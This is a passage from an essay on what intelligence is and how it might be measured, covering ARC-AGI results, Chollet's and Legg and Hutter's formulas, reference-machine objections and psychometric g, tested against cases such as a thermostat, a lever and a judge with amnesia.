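Chollet put the idea into practice with a set of puzzles now called ARC-AGI. Each puzzle shows a few coloured grids and what each one turns into, and the test-taker must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. To keep prior knowledge similar for everyone, the puzzles draw only on things people seem to know from infancy: that objects persist and move as wholes, that some things pursue goals, and the basics of number and geometry. The puzzles that count towards a score are secret, so developers can't build the answers in.

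The second version, ARC-AGI-2, was difficult for AI until recently. The best entry in the 2025 competition scored 24%, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). A year later the winner, Yi-Chia Chen, scored 91.25%, as Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026*.

The newest version, which ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) introduced in March, consists of games with no instructions, rules or stated goals. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain how it works in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*. The player sees a 64 × 64 grid in 16 colours and a list of permitted actions, and has to discover by acting what the grid represents and what counts as winning. The score depends on how many actions the player needs compared with people playing for the first time. To get 100%, a system has to finish every level at least as efficiently as the human baseline. The number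 of actions is fairly close to Chollet's E, since each action gives the player a little more experience of the game.

The best verified score on ARC-AGI-3 was 0.51% in March 2026. By September, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, GPT-6 Astra had scored 99.9% with software that preserved its reasoning between requests. It scored 62.7% when it could keep only the notes it chose to write. With its reasoning preserved, it used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 100% with its reasoning preserved and 70.3% with only its notes. Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest notes-only score, at 81.2%.

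So the best models now learn these games from less experience than a typical person needs. But they wouldn't necessarily score higher on Chollet's full formula, because counting actions leaves out the priors. A language model has trained on a great deal of text about games before it sees its first grid. Chollet wrote in 2019 that nobody should use a test of this kind on systems with more extensive priors than it assumes. Even if only relevant priors count, as a defender of the results might reply, knowing how games usually work is relevant to every game, including a secret one whose rules nobody could have told the model. Adult players have that advantage too, though probably to a lesser extent.

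*The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) compared cost with performance and found that systems with similar accuracy on the ARC tests differed more than a thousandfold in efficiency. Chollet's formula measures efficiency in terms of information and leaves out money, energy and computing time, though he suggests adding terms for some of these.

Others object to the tests themselves. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that they may measure aptitude for one class of abstract puzzle rather than general intelligence. The games partly address this because they require exploration and planning that the grid puzzles don't. But ARC Prize acknowledges that the games' rules and goals are fixed and narrow compared with the real world, and does not claim that Astra has general intelligence. It plans a fourth version for early 2027 to test whether systems can come up with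 new ideas. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) objects more broadly, accepting that acquiring skills efficiently is one form of intelligence but doubting that everything people mean by the word reduces to it. That seems fair, since somebody who uses what they learned years ago to give good advice is also showing intelligence, and Chollet's formula doesn't count that.

### Useful structure

Djordjevic's definition, published in October 2026, could more easily include the adviser. It is close to the acquire-and-apply definition, with "useful internal structure" in place of knowledge, but it also requires compression and, like Wang's definition, assumes limited resources.

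Djordjevic shows why compression matters by adding another agent to his example of two yes-or-no questions, only one of which affects which action is safe. This agent memorises the right action for all four combinations of answers. It never makes a mistake, and neither does an agent that stores only the relevant answer. Both have one bit of useful structure, but the memoriser needs two bits of storage to hold it. By Djordjevic's count, the memoriser also uses at least 24 units of energy to learn, compared with 16 for the simpler agent. One unit is the least energy that can erase one bit. When he tested the agents in 1,000 environments with varying numbers of irrelevant questions, the simpler agent succeeded in all of them and the memoriser in 54%.

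Djordjevic measures efficiency and capability separately. Acquisition efficiency is the gain in useful structure divided by the energy spent gaining it. Adaptive reach is the average chance of success across a range of environments. A trained system that has stopped learning gains no structure, so its acquisition efficiency is zero, but Djordjevic says this doesn't make its intelligence zero. The system still has the structure it gained in training and may still succeed in many environments.

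He also allows the structure to be "learned or evolved", so a spider that spins its web by instinct could have some intelligence under this definition, although Wang would deny it. This makes the thermostat harder to exclude. The definition covers only adaptive systems, and a thermostat never adapts. But if the spider's evolution counts as adaptation, the thermostat's design by engineers presumably could too, which would give it a low but perhaps nonzero adaptive reach.

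### A thermostat that learns

A thermostat that learns when a household is at home changes with experience, so it meets Wang's basic condition. Wang also allows degrees of intelligence: one system is more intelligent than another if it adapts faster, accepts more kinds of information or makes better use of its resources, all else being equal. Wang measures a system's intelligence as the fraction of comparable systems it surpasses. A learning thermostat compared with nine ordinary ones surpasses all nine and gets the top score of 1. Wang recognises that this measure can't be used to compare two arbitrary systems, so a score of 1 doesn't mean the thermostat is as intelligent as a person.

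Chollet's formula is stricter. Suppose the family leaves and returns at the same times every week. After several weeks, the shortest program that fits the past is a repeating weekly timetable, and that timetable will still be correct next week. Generalization difficulty is therefore zero, and so is the thermostat's score, even though it has learned something nobody built in. To score above zero, it would have to handle a change the timetable doesn't cover, for example by noticing from two unusual mornings that somebody has changed shifts. If its engineers had programmed it to look for exactly that, most of the credit would again go to them.

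Defenders of the learning requirement can answer those who find it odd that so small an addition could make a thermostat intelligent. They only have to call it slightly intelligent, and their reason for doing so doesn't extend to the lever. A harder case arises if the owner switches the learning off and a second thermostat leaves the factory with the same timetable already in it. The two devices then behave identically. If having learned were enough for intelligence, the first would be intelligent and the second would not, though they differ only in their history. Chollet avoids this by denying intelligence to both once neither can learn, and Djordjevic by giving both the same adaptive reach.

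### A person who can't form new memories

Suppose a brain injury leaves a retired judge unable to form lasting memories. She can still follow an argument, explain the law she learned decades ago and solve a puzzle she has never seen, but an hour later she doesn't remember doing any of this. If intelligence requires lasting change, she is no longer intelligent, a conclusion hardly anyone would accept.

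The best reply is that she still learns but soon forgets what she learned. While she works on the puzzle, she tries something, sees that it fails and rules it out. She can get credit for this under Chollet's formula, because he assumes for simplicity that a learner carries nothing over from one task to the next, so forgetting the puzzle afterwards doesn't lower her score. She would do badly only at skills that take longer to learn than her memory lasts, such as playing the violin.

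This reply doesn't cover her knowledge of the law. If her memory shrank until she couldn't connect one attempt at a puzzle with the next, she might still answer simple legal questions correctly. Chollet would have to attribute her answers to skill left over from earlier intelligence. Djordjevic could say that she still has useful structure but can no longer add to it, which describes the injury's effect more naturally.

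### A model whose weights don't change

Training adjusts a language model's numerical weights, which usually stay fixed once the model is in use. In 2019 Chollet used a network trained to play one game as an example of a skill program, meaning the product of an intelligent system. The intelligent system in his example was the training procedure. By analogy, a language model in use would be a very large skill program with no intelligence of its own.

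But models with fixed weights now learn new games. Zeng and colleagues had models write out the rules of each ARC-AGI-3 game as a program, test the program's predictions against what had happened so far, and use it to plan. This method reached about 99% on the public games. Chollet's own examples of an intelligent system include a program that looks at an ARC puzzle and writes another program to solve it. By that standard, the model together with the rules it has written down is intelligent, even if the weights alone are the product of an earlier learning process.

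The notes and the retained reasoning are essential. The official test at first discarded the reasoning of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, after each action, and according to The Decoder the model scored 7.8%. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), OpenAI reports that when the model could keep its reasoning and summarise it as it grew long, it solved all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first in the official test. Without that record, the model was much like the judge with the shortest memory. It had trouble building on what it had just found out, though it still had everything it had learned in training.

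A critic can reply that this isn't learning, because it doesn't last. When the conversation ends, the model is unchanged. The trace that a thermostat keeps between one switch and the next doesn't last either, and nobody calls that learning. The two traces differ in how much they hold and for how long, and the thermostat's holds a single bit. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes agents that record confirmed rules, rejected hypotheses and reusable code in files, which remain available after the text that the model can read at one time has been replaced. Frieder's best entry scored 75.56% on the public leaderboard without training any weights on the test games. An owner could keep such files for years, and an agent that consulted them would still respond differently because of what it had found out earlier.

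## The case for measuring success across many environments

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter judge a system by how well it performs, regardless of how it acquired its abilities. Their informal definition equates intelligence with an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", where an agent is any system that takes in observations and chooses actions. It combines features that recur in the definitions they collected: an agent interacts with its surroundings, succeeds at some goal, and can adapt to other goals and surroundings. The definition doesn't mention learning because they consider it implied. An agent that can't learn will fail in most environments it wasn't prepared for.

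Success across many environments also implies knowledge, because an agent may have to know a great deal to do well in some of them. A library still isn't intelligent by this measure, since it achieves nothing with the knowledge it holds. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter suggest that information is merely data unless something can use it effectively for a number of purposes. By that standard, a thermostat's temperature reading is merely data, because the thermostat can use it for only one purpose.

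The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group that works on the risks of advanced AI, adopted the definition because people usually care about performance, whether it comes from consciousness or brute calculation. MIRI's *What is Intelligence?* also quotes the engineer James Albus, who wanted a definition that covered everything from a thermostat to the most sophisticated computer possible. But MIRI divides performance by the resources used, which Legg and Hutter reject. They argue that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, nobody would call it more intelligent just because its brain was smaller. Dividing by resources might also give a strip of metal a large score despite its tiny performance, because it uses so few resources.

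### The formula

Legg and Hutter turn the definition into a single number:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ)

- π is the agent's policy. Given everything the agent has observed, done and earned so far, it sets the probability of each possible next action.
- μ is an environment. Given the same history, it sets the probability of each possible next observation and reward. A reward is a number that indicates how well the agent is doing, so the environment also determines the goal.
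- Σ means adding up over all environments that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect to earn in μ, from 0 to 1.
- K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of μ, the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates it on some chosen computer, called the reference machine.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of μ in the total. Each extra bit of complexity halves it.
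- Υ(π) is the result, which Legg and Hutter call the agent's universal intelligence.

The weights are necessary because infinitely many environments can't all count equally in a finite total. Legg and Hutter give simpler environments more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. IQ tests reward the same preference. The expected next number in the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 is 10, although the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also gives those four numbers for k = 1 to 4 and continues with 58.

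Complexity and difficulty are different, since a very complicated environment could give the full reward whatever the agent does. Even so, Hibbard (2008), in *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence*, objects that longer programs generally pose harder questions, which arguably deserve more weight. He concedes that infinitely many weights with a finite total must eventually shrink towards zero. But *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) points out that environments with a complexity of at most 100 bits almost completely determine an agent's score, even though almost all environments are more complex than that. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes the idea of measuring decisions across many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor.

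Any useful measure has to give some environments more weight than others. Hibbard took finite environments that never return to an earlier state, gave the same weight to all those of the same size, and proved that every agent then gets the same score. With these weights, an environment's past behaviour gives no information about its future, so an agent gains nothing by learning.

### How simple agents rank

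As with Chollet's formula, nobody can calculate these scores exactly, so Legg and Hutter rank a few agents by informal argument. An agent that acts at random comes lowest, apart from any that try to do badly. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, also scores very low. It excels at chess but can do nothing else, and chess carries little weight because it is a fairly complex environment.

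A very basic learner outranks it. The learner keeps a table of the rewards that followed each action after each observation. 90% of the time it takes the action that looks best, and otherwise it picks one at random. This is enough to exploit simple regularities in many environments. A better version remembers the last two rounds, so it can succeed in environments where the only way to earn a reward is to switch actions every round.

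A still better agent looks two rounds ahead. Legg and Hutter illustrate this with a playground slide. In round k, an agent at the bottom can rest and earn 2^(−k−4), or climb and earn nothing. If it climbs, it slides down in the next round and earns 2^(−k−1). Resting for two rounds earns about 0.09 × 2^(−k), while climbing and sliding earns 0.5 × 2^(−k), over five times as much. An agent that considers only the next reward stays at the bottom, except when it climbs by chance.

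AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter devised, would get the highest possible score, but no computer could run it. It considers every environment that fits its history so far, weights them as the formula does, and takes the action with the highest expected reward. Legg and Hutter don't know where a person would rank. They wonder whether people would score much higher than some learning algorithms, because much of the human brain is specialised for human senses.

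### A thermostat in three environments

A toy version of the formula with only three environments shows how a thermostat scores. Each environment lasts 100 rounds. The room is cold in half the rounds and warm in the other half, and in each round the agent turns a furnace on or off. A correct action earns 0.01. Environment A rewards turning the furnace on when the room is cold and off when it is warm. B rewards the reverse, and C uses A's rule for the first 50 rounds and B's for the last 50. Suppose A and B each take 3 bits to describe, and C takes 5.

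Three agents face these environments. The thermostat always follows A's rule. The second agent always leaves the furnace on. The third is a learner that makes five mistakes before it learns the right rule, and five more if the rule changes.

| Environment | K | Weight | Thermostat | Always on | Learner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 1/8 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.95 |
| B | 3 | 1/8 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.95 |
| C | 5 | 1/32 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
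| **Υ** | | | **0.141** | **0.141** | **0.266** |

The thermostat's score is 1/8 × 1 + 1/8 × 0 + 1/32 × 0.5, or about 0.141. A furnace with a jammed switch gets the same score, and the learner scores nearly twice as much. The thermostat's rule helps it in A but hurts it equally in B.

This tie is an instance of a general theorem by Samuel Alexander and Hutter. Alexander and Pedersen restate and extend it in *Explicit Legg-Hutter intelligence calculations which suggest non-Archimedean intelligence*. They let rewards be negative, so that the total runs from −1 to 1. Every environment then has a mirror image in which each reward has the opposite sign. B is the mirror image of A if a mistake loses as much reward as a correct action gains. If the reference machine gives every environment the same complexity as its mirror image, any agent whose actions don't depend on its rewards, including the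 thermostat and the jammed furnace, scores exactly 0. The learner, with its rewards rescaled in this way, scores 0.25.

On the original scale from 0 to 1, every agent scores above zero, even a stone that does nothing, because some environments give a reward whatever the agent does. A defender of the inclusive view might take this as proof that everything has a little intelligence, but the positive score depends on where the scale starts.

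### Why the lever gets the same score

The formula needs only a list of inputs and outputs, so it can also score a lever. An input of 1 means a cold room or a push on the lever, and 0 means a warm room or no push. An output of 1 means a running furnace or a raised stone, and 0 means an idle furnace or a stone on the ground.

| Input | Thermostat's output | Lever's output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
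| 0 | 0 | 0 |

The thermostat and the lever have the same policy π, so they earn the same reward in every environment and get the same score on every reference machine. The thermostat's feedback makes no difference to the score, because the part of the loop that runs through the furnace and the air belongs to the environment. The lever would heat the house just as well if a cold room pushed down on one end and the other end opened the furnace's fuel valve.

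A finer coding could separate the thermostat from the lever. If a third input meant that the room was near the set point, the thermostat would respond to it by leaving the furnace as it was. Its output would then depend on its last action, while the lever's would depend only on the present push. But the thermostat would still ignore its rewards, so it wouldn't score above zero on Alexander and Hutter's version of the scale.

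Legg and Hutter wouldn't see the tie as a fault. They call their approach "unabashedly functional" and say they don't care whether a successful agent uses a clever algorithm or a gigantic table of ready-made answers. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) instead uses a measure that distinguishes a table from an algorithm even when their outputs match. That measure may not separate the thermostat from the lever, because both devices amount to the same two-row table. Anyone who thinks the thermostat has some intelligence and the lever has none needs a reason from outside this table.

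### The choice of reference machine

The length of a program depends on the machine that runs it, much as the length of a text depends on its language. Any universal machine can run another's programs through an interpreter of fixed length, so switching machines changes K by at most a constant number of bits. For many purposes this hardly matters, but even a few bits can change how the agents rank.

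On another machine, the three toy environments might have complexities of 1, 6 and 6 bits. No complexity would change by more than 3 bits, so no weight would change by more than a factor of eight. The thermostat would score 1/2 × 1 + 1/64 × 0 + 1/64 × 0.5, or about 0.508. The learner would score 1/2 × 0.95 + 1/64 × 0.95 + 1/64 × 0.9, or about 0.504. The thermostat would now rank as more intelligent than the learner, although neither has changed.

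Hibbard proved that one can do this with any environment. For every environment μ and every ε > 0, he constructed a reference machine that gives each agent π a score of at least V(π, μ)/2 and less than V(π, μ)/2 + ε. The one-digit program "1" runs μ, so μ gets a weight of 1/2. Every other useful program has to start with a long row of zeros, so the combined weight of all other environments is less than ε. When ε is small, an agent's universal intelligence on this machine is almost exactly half its success in μ. If μ is environment A, no agent can outscore the thermostat by as much as ε.

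Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, went further. They work with a somewhat wider class of environments, and treat the choice of machine as a choice of weights w that are positive for every environment and add up to at most 1. Two of their results are:

- For any computable policy π and any ε > 0, there are weights w under which π scores within ε of the highest score possible under w.
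- For any version of AIXI and any ε > 0, there are weights w under which that AIXI scores at most ε, while the highest possible score is at least 1 − ε.

For any computable policy π, some choice of weights makes π score almost as high as any policy can. This includes a thermostat's policy and the policy of doing nothing. The proof puts nearly all of the weight on an environment that behaves like the average of all the others while the agent follows π, but gives no further reward once the agent departs from it. Leike and Hutter call such weights dogmatic because even AIXI will follow π to avoid losing all future reward, unless it expects almost no reward from π. They conclude that the measure, which Hutter co-invented, is "entirely subjective".

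### Replies

The theorem proves that bad machines exist, but not whether a sensible person would choose one. Legg and Hutter acknowledged in 2007 that a different machine could change how agents rank. They expected the effect to be small for highly intelligent agents as long as the machines were simple, but it is hard to say which machines are simple without using some machine as the standard. Markus Müller tried to rank machines by how short a program each needs to simulate the others, but found that the method gives no stable answer. One could also require that a candidate machine and some trusted machine each need only a short interpreter to run the other's programs. Leike and Hutter object that this only moves the choice to the trusted machine. The requirement also might not exclude much, since by their bound, with ε at one in a thousand, the dogmatic machine needs at most ten extra bits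 to run the ordinary one's programs. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) still offers only a partial answer to which machines are natural.

In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness (2011) generated random programs in BF, a programming language with eight symbols, and used each program as an environment. They ran each one twice, the second time with the rewards reversed, so an agent that acts at random scores 0. A thermostat would score 0 on average for the same reason.

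In trials of 100,000 rounds, the agents ranked in the order Legg and Veness expected. Random action scored lowest, followed by an agent that only tracks the average reward of each action, then several standard learning algorithms. MC-AIXI, a workable approximation of AIXI, scored highest, though it learned slowly and lost its lead in shorter trials. The results stayed much the same when Legg and Veness changed the number of symbols the machine could store in a cell, or swapped the order in which it produced observations and rewards. These are small changes to a single machine, and they acknowledge that they have only one data point. But it was the first machine they tried, so it is less likely that the results depend on a special choice of machine.

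Another remedy is to let agents train on sample environments before the test, as Legg and Hutter suggested. In the toy case, about 94% of the samples on the machine that favours A would be A, so the learner would learn to try A's rule first. It would then score 1 in A and 0.95 in both B and C, giving an overall score of 0.530. That again puts it slightly ahead of the thermostat, which can't benefit from practice and stays at 0.508.

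People could also agree on one machine. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) proposes this for the related problem of prediction: everyone would adopt the same minimal machine and state any other background knowledge separately. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) keeps one reference machine fixed while comparing how much work different systems need for the same goal. Agreement makes scores comparable and prevents anyone from choosing a machine to suit a favourite agent, but it can't show that the agreed order is the true one.

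The most promising reply is to give up neutrality and weight environments by how much they resemble the real world. Hibbard favoured this in 2008, and Legg and Veness thought it the best choice for anyone using a complex machine. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) makes a good case for it by pointing out that nobody would want to ride in a car driven by AIXI, which starts with no knowledge of roads, even though AIXI would do better than a self-driving system at tasks unrelated to driving.

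Legg and Hutter now use the measure more loosely. In *From AGI to ASI* (2026), written with Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, they call their use of it "not literal" and accept that the choice of machine may matter in practice. They suggest that anyone who finds "all computable tasks" too broad could restrict the measure to tasks of current and future human interest, or give those tasks more weight. A strict restriction would invalidate many of the proofs about AIXI and make intelligence partly a matter of what people want done. But keeping a room at a fixed temperature is only one of many things people want done, so a learner that could manage even a few of the others would probably outscore the thermostat.

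## The psychometric account

Legg and Hutter start with a definition and work towards a measure. Psychometricians, the psychologists who build and analyse mental tests, mostly work in the opposite direction. They start with differences in people's test scores and try to work out from the pattern what the tests have in common.

The psychologist Edwin Boring described the psychometric approach in *Intelligence as the Tests Test It* (1923). He observed that when many people take an intelligence test, their scores vary widely. People who retake the test can't change their scores much, however hard they try, and a different test ranks them in roughly the same order. Boring concluded that "intelligence is what the tests test", meaning that measurable intelligence can at first be defined only as whatever lets people score well on such tests.

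The definition sounds circular, but Boring called it narrow and expected observation to extend it. He also wished psychologists had picked a more technical word, because the ordinary meaning of "intelligence" is much broader. For example, some competent army surgeons had scored low on the tests. Boring thought their low scores implied only that they had become competent relatively late, and he didn't doubt their knowledge or skill.

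### One factor behind several tests

Spearman (1904), in *"General Intelligence," Objectively Determined and Measured*, had already offered a statistical explanation for Boring's common order by proposing that a single general factor, now called g, contributes to performance on every mental test. People who do well on verbal tests also tend to do well on spatial, memory and other tests. Gignac and Szodorai (2024), in *Defining intelligence*, put the average correlation between different abilities at about 0.45 to 0.50, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 means the scores rise and fall exactly together.

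Suppose many people take three tests. Vocabulary and number series correlate at 0.56, vocabulary and spatial puzzles at 0.48, and number series and spatial puzzles at 0.42. If one factor accounts for all of this, each test has a loading, which is its own correlation with the factor, and the correlation between any two tests is the product of their loadings. Calling the loadings a, b and c,

ab = 0.56, ac = 0.48, bc = 0.42.

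Multiplying the first two equations and dividing by the third gives a² = 0.56 × 0.48 / 0.42 = 0.64, so a = 0.8, and therefore b = 0.7 and c = 0.6. The square of a loading is the share of the variation in scores that the factor accounts for, which here is 64% for vocabulary, 49% for number series and 36% for puzzles. The rest comes from abilities specific to each test and from luck. Among people with the same g, vocabulary scores would not help predict puzzle scores.

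The perfect fit is weak evidence for a single factor, because three loadings can match almost any three positive correlations. A fourth test allows a real check, because four loadings must then match six correlations. If the fourth test has a loading of 0.5, one factor is enough only if that test correlates with the others at 0.40, 0.35 and 0.30.

### Why one factor need not be one cause

Even a set of tests that passes this check doesn't prove that a single ability lies behind the scores. Godfrey Thomson pointed out in 1916 that overlapping samples of many small abilities would produce the same pattern. Suppose the mind has 10,000 small abilities, all independent of one another and equally important. Vocabulary draws on 6,400 of them at random, number series on 4,900 and puzzles on 3,600. Vocabulary and number series will then share about 3,136 abilities, and their correlation is the number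 they share divided by the square root of the product of the numbers they use:

3,136 / √(6,400 × 4,900) = 0.56.

The other two correlations are 0.48 and 0.42, so factor analysis gives the same loadings as before. A fourth test that drew on 2,500 abilities would also pass the check. Yet nobody in this example has a general ability, only thousands of small ones.

*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) therefore separates psychometric g, a statistical summary of test scores, from psychological g, a real capacity that causes them. Few people dispute psychometric g, but psychological g has several rivals besides Thomson's theory. One is mutualism, the idea that abilities help each other grow, as when a child who reads well learns more from a maths book. Another is that different tests use overlapping sets of mental processes, with no single process common to all of them.

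Some evidence suggests a shared cause within each person. Gignac and Szodorai describe an experiment in which 101 people took nine tests on 100 occasions over six months. When people did better than usual on working memory tests, they also tended to do better at remembering events. This relationship was weaker than the one between people, and a good night's sleep might explain some of it.

### Fluid and crystallized ability

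The psychologist Raymond Cattell divided general intelligence into two broad abilities. Fluid ability is the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, such as finding the rule in a series of shapes. Crystallized ability is the knowledge and skills a person has learned, such as vocabulary. According to Cattell's investment theory, people use their fluid ability to learn, so differences in what they know arise partly from differences in fluid ability, and also from schooling and interest.

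The distinction between fluid and crystallized ability is the closest psychometrics comes to the acquire-and-apply definition. Fluid ability helps a person acquire knowledge, and crystallized ability is the knowledge they can apply. The match isn't exact, because people also use fluid ability on puzzles that teach them nothing lasting. The judge who can't form new memories shows why it helps to keep these abilities separate. Her knowledge of the law is crystallized, and she solves new puzzles with fluid ability. Her injury affects another ability, storing new information. A psychometrician can describe this without deciding whether she is still intelligent.

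Later work by John Horn and John Carroll extended Cattell's scheme into the Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory, which many modern IQ tests follow. It places g at the top, more than a dozen broad abilities below it, and over 80 narrow ones, such as memory span, at the bottom. Some of its supporters leave out g and keep only the broad abilities, which correlate with one another.

Learning efficiency is one of 17 broad abilities in a 2018 version of the theory. Gignac and Szodorai cite this in disagreeing with Chollet, arguing that learning is too narrow a basis for defining intelligence. They also cite inspection time, the shortest glimpse that lets a person tell which of two lines is longer. A typical adult needs about 45 milliseconds, and people who need less tend to do better on complex tests (the correlation is about −0.50). The task requires almost no knowledge or learning. But a defender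 of the learning requirement can reply that quick perception might help people learn, and that something can correlate with intelligence without being part of it.

### What experts agree on

Snyderman and Rothman (1987), in *Survey of Expert Opinion on Intelligence and Aptitude Testing*, asked specialists whether the capacity to acquire knowledge belongs to intelligence. In September 1984 they mailed 48 questions to 1,020 members of scholarly organisations in psychology, education and related fields, and 661 people (65%) completed them. One question asked respondents to check which of 13 descriptions they considered important elements of intelligence. Another asked which of these the usual tests failed to measure adequately. The table gives some of the answers.

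| Element | Checked it as important | Of those, thought tests measure it inadequately |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning or abstract thought | 99% | 20% |
| Solving problems | 98% | 27% |
| Capacity to acquire knowledge | 96% | 42% |
| Adapting to one's surroundings | 77% | 75% |
| General knowledge | 62% | 11% |
| Goal-directedness | 24% | 64% |

Nearly all the experts thought that the capacity to acquire knowledge was important, and far fewer thought that having knowledge was. This doesn't mean they endorsed the dictionary definition, because respondents could check as many items as they liked, and somebody who checked both reasoning and acquiring knowledge may have thought that neither was enough alone. The doubts about measurement are understandable, since a test that lasts an hour or two mostly measures what people can already do.

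The low figure for goal-directedness is probably only weak evidence against Wang, and against Legg and Hutter, who all make goals essential. The item appeared on the same list as "achievement motivation", so many respondents probably took it to mean determination, which a person can lack while still having goals.

The experts agreed less on other matters. Of them, 58% thought test results were best described by a general factor with narrower ones under it, while 13% preferred entirely separate abilities. Only 53% thought psychologists and educators had a consensus on which kinds of behaviour are intelligent. Rindermann, Coyle and Becker's later *Expert survey* (2013) again ranked the capacity to acquire knowledge below reasoning, abstract thinking and problem solving.

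After the book *The Bell Curve* started a public argument about IQ in the 1990s, researchers published two statements meant to set out what the field agreed on. Linda Gottfredson wrote one in 1994, and 52 professors signed it. It defined intelligence as a general capacity that includes reasoning, planning, solving problems, understanding complex ideas and learning from experience. Ulric Neisser led the American Psychological Association task force that wrote the other. The task force was more cautious. It described intelligence by how individuals differ, such as in how well they understand complex ideas, adapt to their environment and learn from experience, and it accepted that intelligence could be conceived of in many ways.

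Both statements mention learning, but neither defines intelligence as learning alone. Gignac and Szodorai criticize definitions like Gottfredson's for merely listing examples of abilities. The criticism is fair, particularly for borderline cases, because the list doesn't specify how many of the abilities a system needs, or how much of each.

### Why a thermostat has no score

An IQ score compares a person with other people. The usual formula is

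IQ = 100 + 15 × (score − average score) / standard deviation,

where the standard deviation measures how widely the scores spread. A thousand identical thermostats would all get the same score on any test. Each score would equal the average, and the standard deviation would be zero, so the formula would give 0/0. The correlation between any two tests would also be 0/0, which leaves nothing for factor analysis to work on. The thermostats' IQ isn't low; it is undefined. This differs from Chollet's formula, which gives a thermostat zero, and from Legg and Hutter's, which gives it a definite score for any choice of reference machine.

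Comparing a thermostat or a lever with people doesn't help, because neither device can take the tests. A thermostat responds only to temperature, so it can't answer a vocabulary question. Someone could submit a blank answer sheet for either device and look up the result in a table of human scores, but the number would mean as little as the score of a person who slept through the test.

Real thermostats do vary a little, so a psychometrician could in principle apply factor analysis to them. Suppose an engineer tests 500 thermostats of different makes for accuracy, speed and reliability, and finds correlations of 0.56, 0.48 and 0.42. The loadings are again 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6. But the engineer would call this factor build quality, and nobody would call it intelligence. The arithmetic is the same as for people, so the difference must lie in the tests. Psychologists use vocabulary and reasoning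 tests because they already think these take intelligence to do well. Factor analysis can then show how performances on those tests correlate, but it can't show that switching a furnace also takes intelligence.

Boring applied a similar standard to animals and wouldn't accept a maze as a test of intelligence until correlations had shown a connection. Researchers have since reported general factors in mice, dogs and orangutans, so the method isn't limited to people, but it does require a group whose members differ.

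The psychologist Arthur Jensen, a leading defender of g, stressed that nobody can identify it in a single person, because it describes variation between people. If only one person were left alive, they would have no measurable g, but they could still reason and learn. Likewise, a thermostat's undefined score is no evidence that it lacks intelligence. Psychometrics explains how intelligent beings differ better than it explains what makes something intelligent.

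### Achievement or intelligence?

Gignac and Szodorai offer a definition that applies to single systems. They define human intelligence as a person's maximal capacity to achieve a new goal through perceptual and cognitive processes, and artificial intelligence as the same capacity in an artificial system that uses algorithms. Because the goal must be new, their definition excludes achievement, such as passing a law exam after years of study, and expertise, such as mastering a field through long practice, though intelligence probably contributes to both.

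Their best example is two students who practised repeating lists of digits. Most adults can manage about seven. After roughly 250 hours, one student could repeat 68 and the other 82. Practice like this brings little benefit elsewhere. In another experiment, training people to remember digits didn't improve their memory for letters. A digit test is a useful sign of general ability in somebody who has never practised, but in these students it mostly measured the practice.

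On this definition a thermostat isn't intelligent, because its makers built it to hold a set temperature and it can't take on another goal. Gignac and Szodorai also don't treat adaptation as intelligence, since skin adapts to sunlight by tanning. This is a direct objection to the inclusive view.

Gignac and Szodorai concluded in 2024 that AI systems had shown achievement and perhaps expertise, but much less evidence of intelligence, because developers often train the systems on material that the tests contain. That conclusion is now out of date, because the best models have since learned unfamiliar games with no instructions, which is the kind of evidence the two researchers found lacking.

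### A general factor in language models

Unlike identical thermostats, language models differ from one another and can take many of the same tests. Gignac and Szodorai suggest that "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) should mean the shared variation in performance across AI systems, as g does for people. Most people instead use the term for AI that is roughly as capable as a human. By Gignac and Szodorai's definition, a group of weak systems could show AGI if those that did better at one task also did better at others.

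Several studies have found such a factor. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2024) compared 591 models on 12 tests. The average correlation between tests was 0.73, according to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), and one factor accounted for about 66% of the variation. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports 75% for 156 models on 10 tests. In people, one factor usually accounts for between 35% and 60% of the variation, depending on the tests and the method.

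But models aren't like a random sample of people. Later ones tend to be better at everything, and that alone would make the tests correlate, just as shoe size and vocabulary correlate among children aged five to fifteen because both increase with age. Krakauer checked for this with 19 models and five tests. One factor accounted for 90% of the variation before he removed the effect of release date and 77% after, so steady progress explains only part of the factor. Models also learn from much of the same text, and companies improve them with the same tests in mind. As with Thomson's small abilities, the correlations can't show which of these causes is at work, or whether the models also share a general ability.

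Krakauer suggests that the factor has weakened as companies have developed models specialised for reasoning. On four tests, it accounted for 92% of the variation among eight models released from March 2023 to March 2024, but only 64% among four released from September 2024 onwards. He acknowledges that four models are too few to confirm the change.

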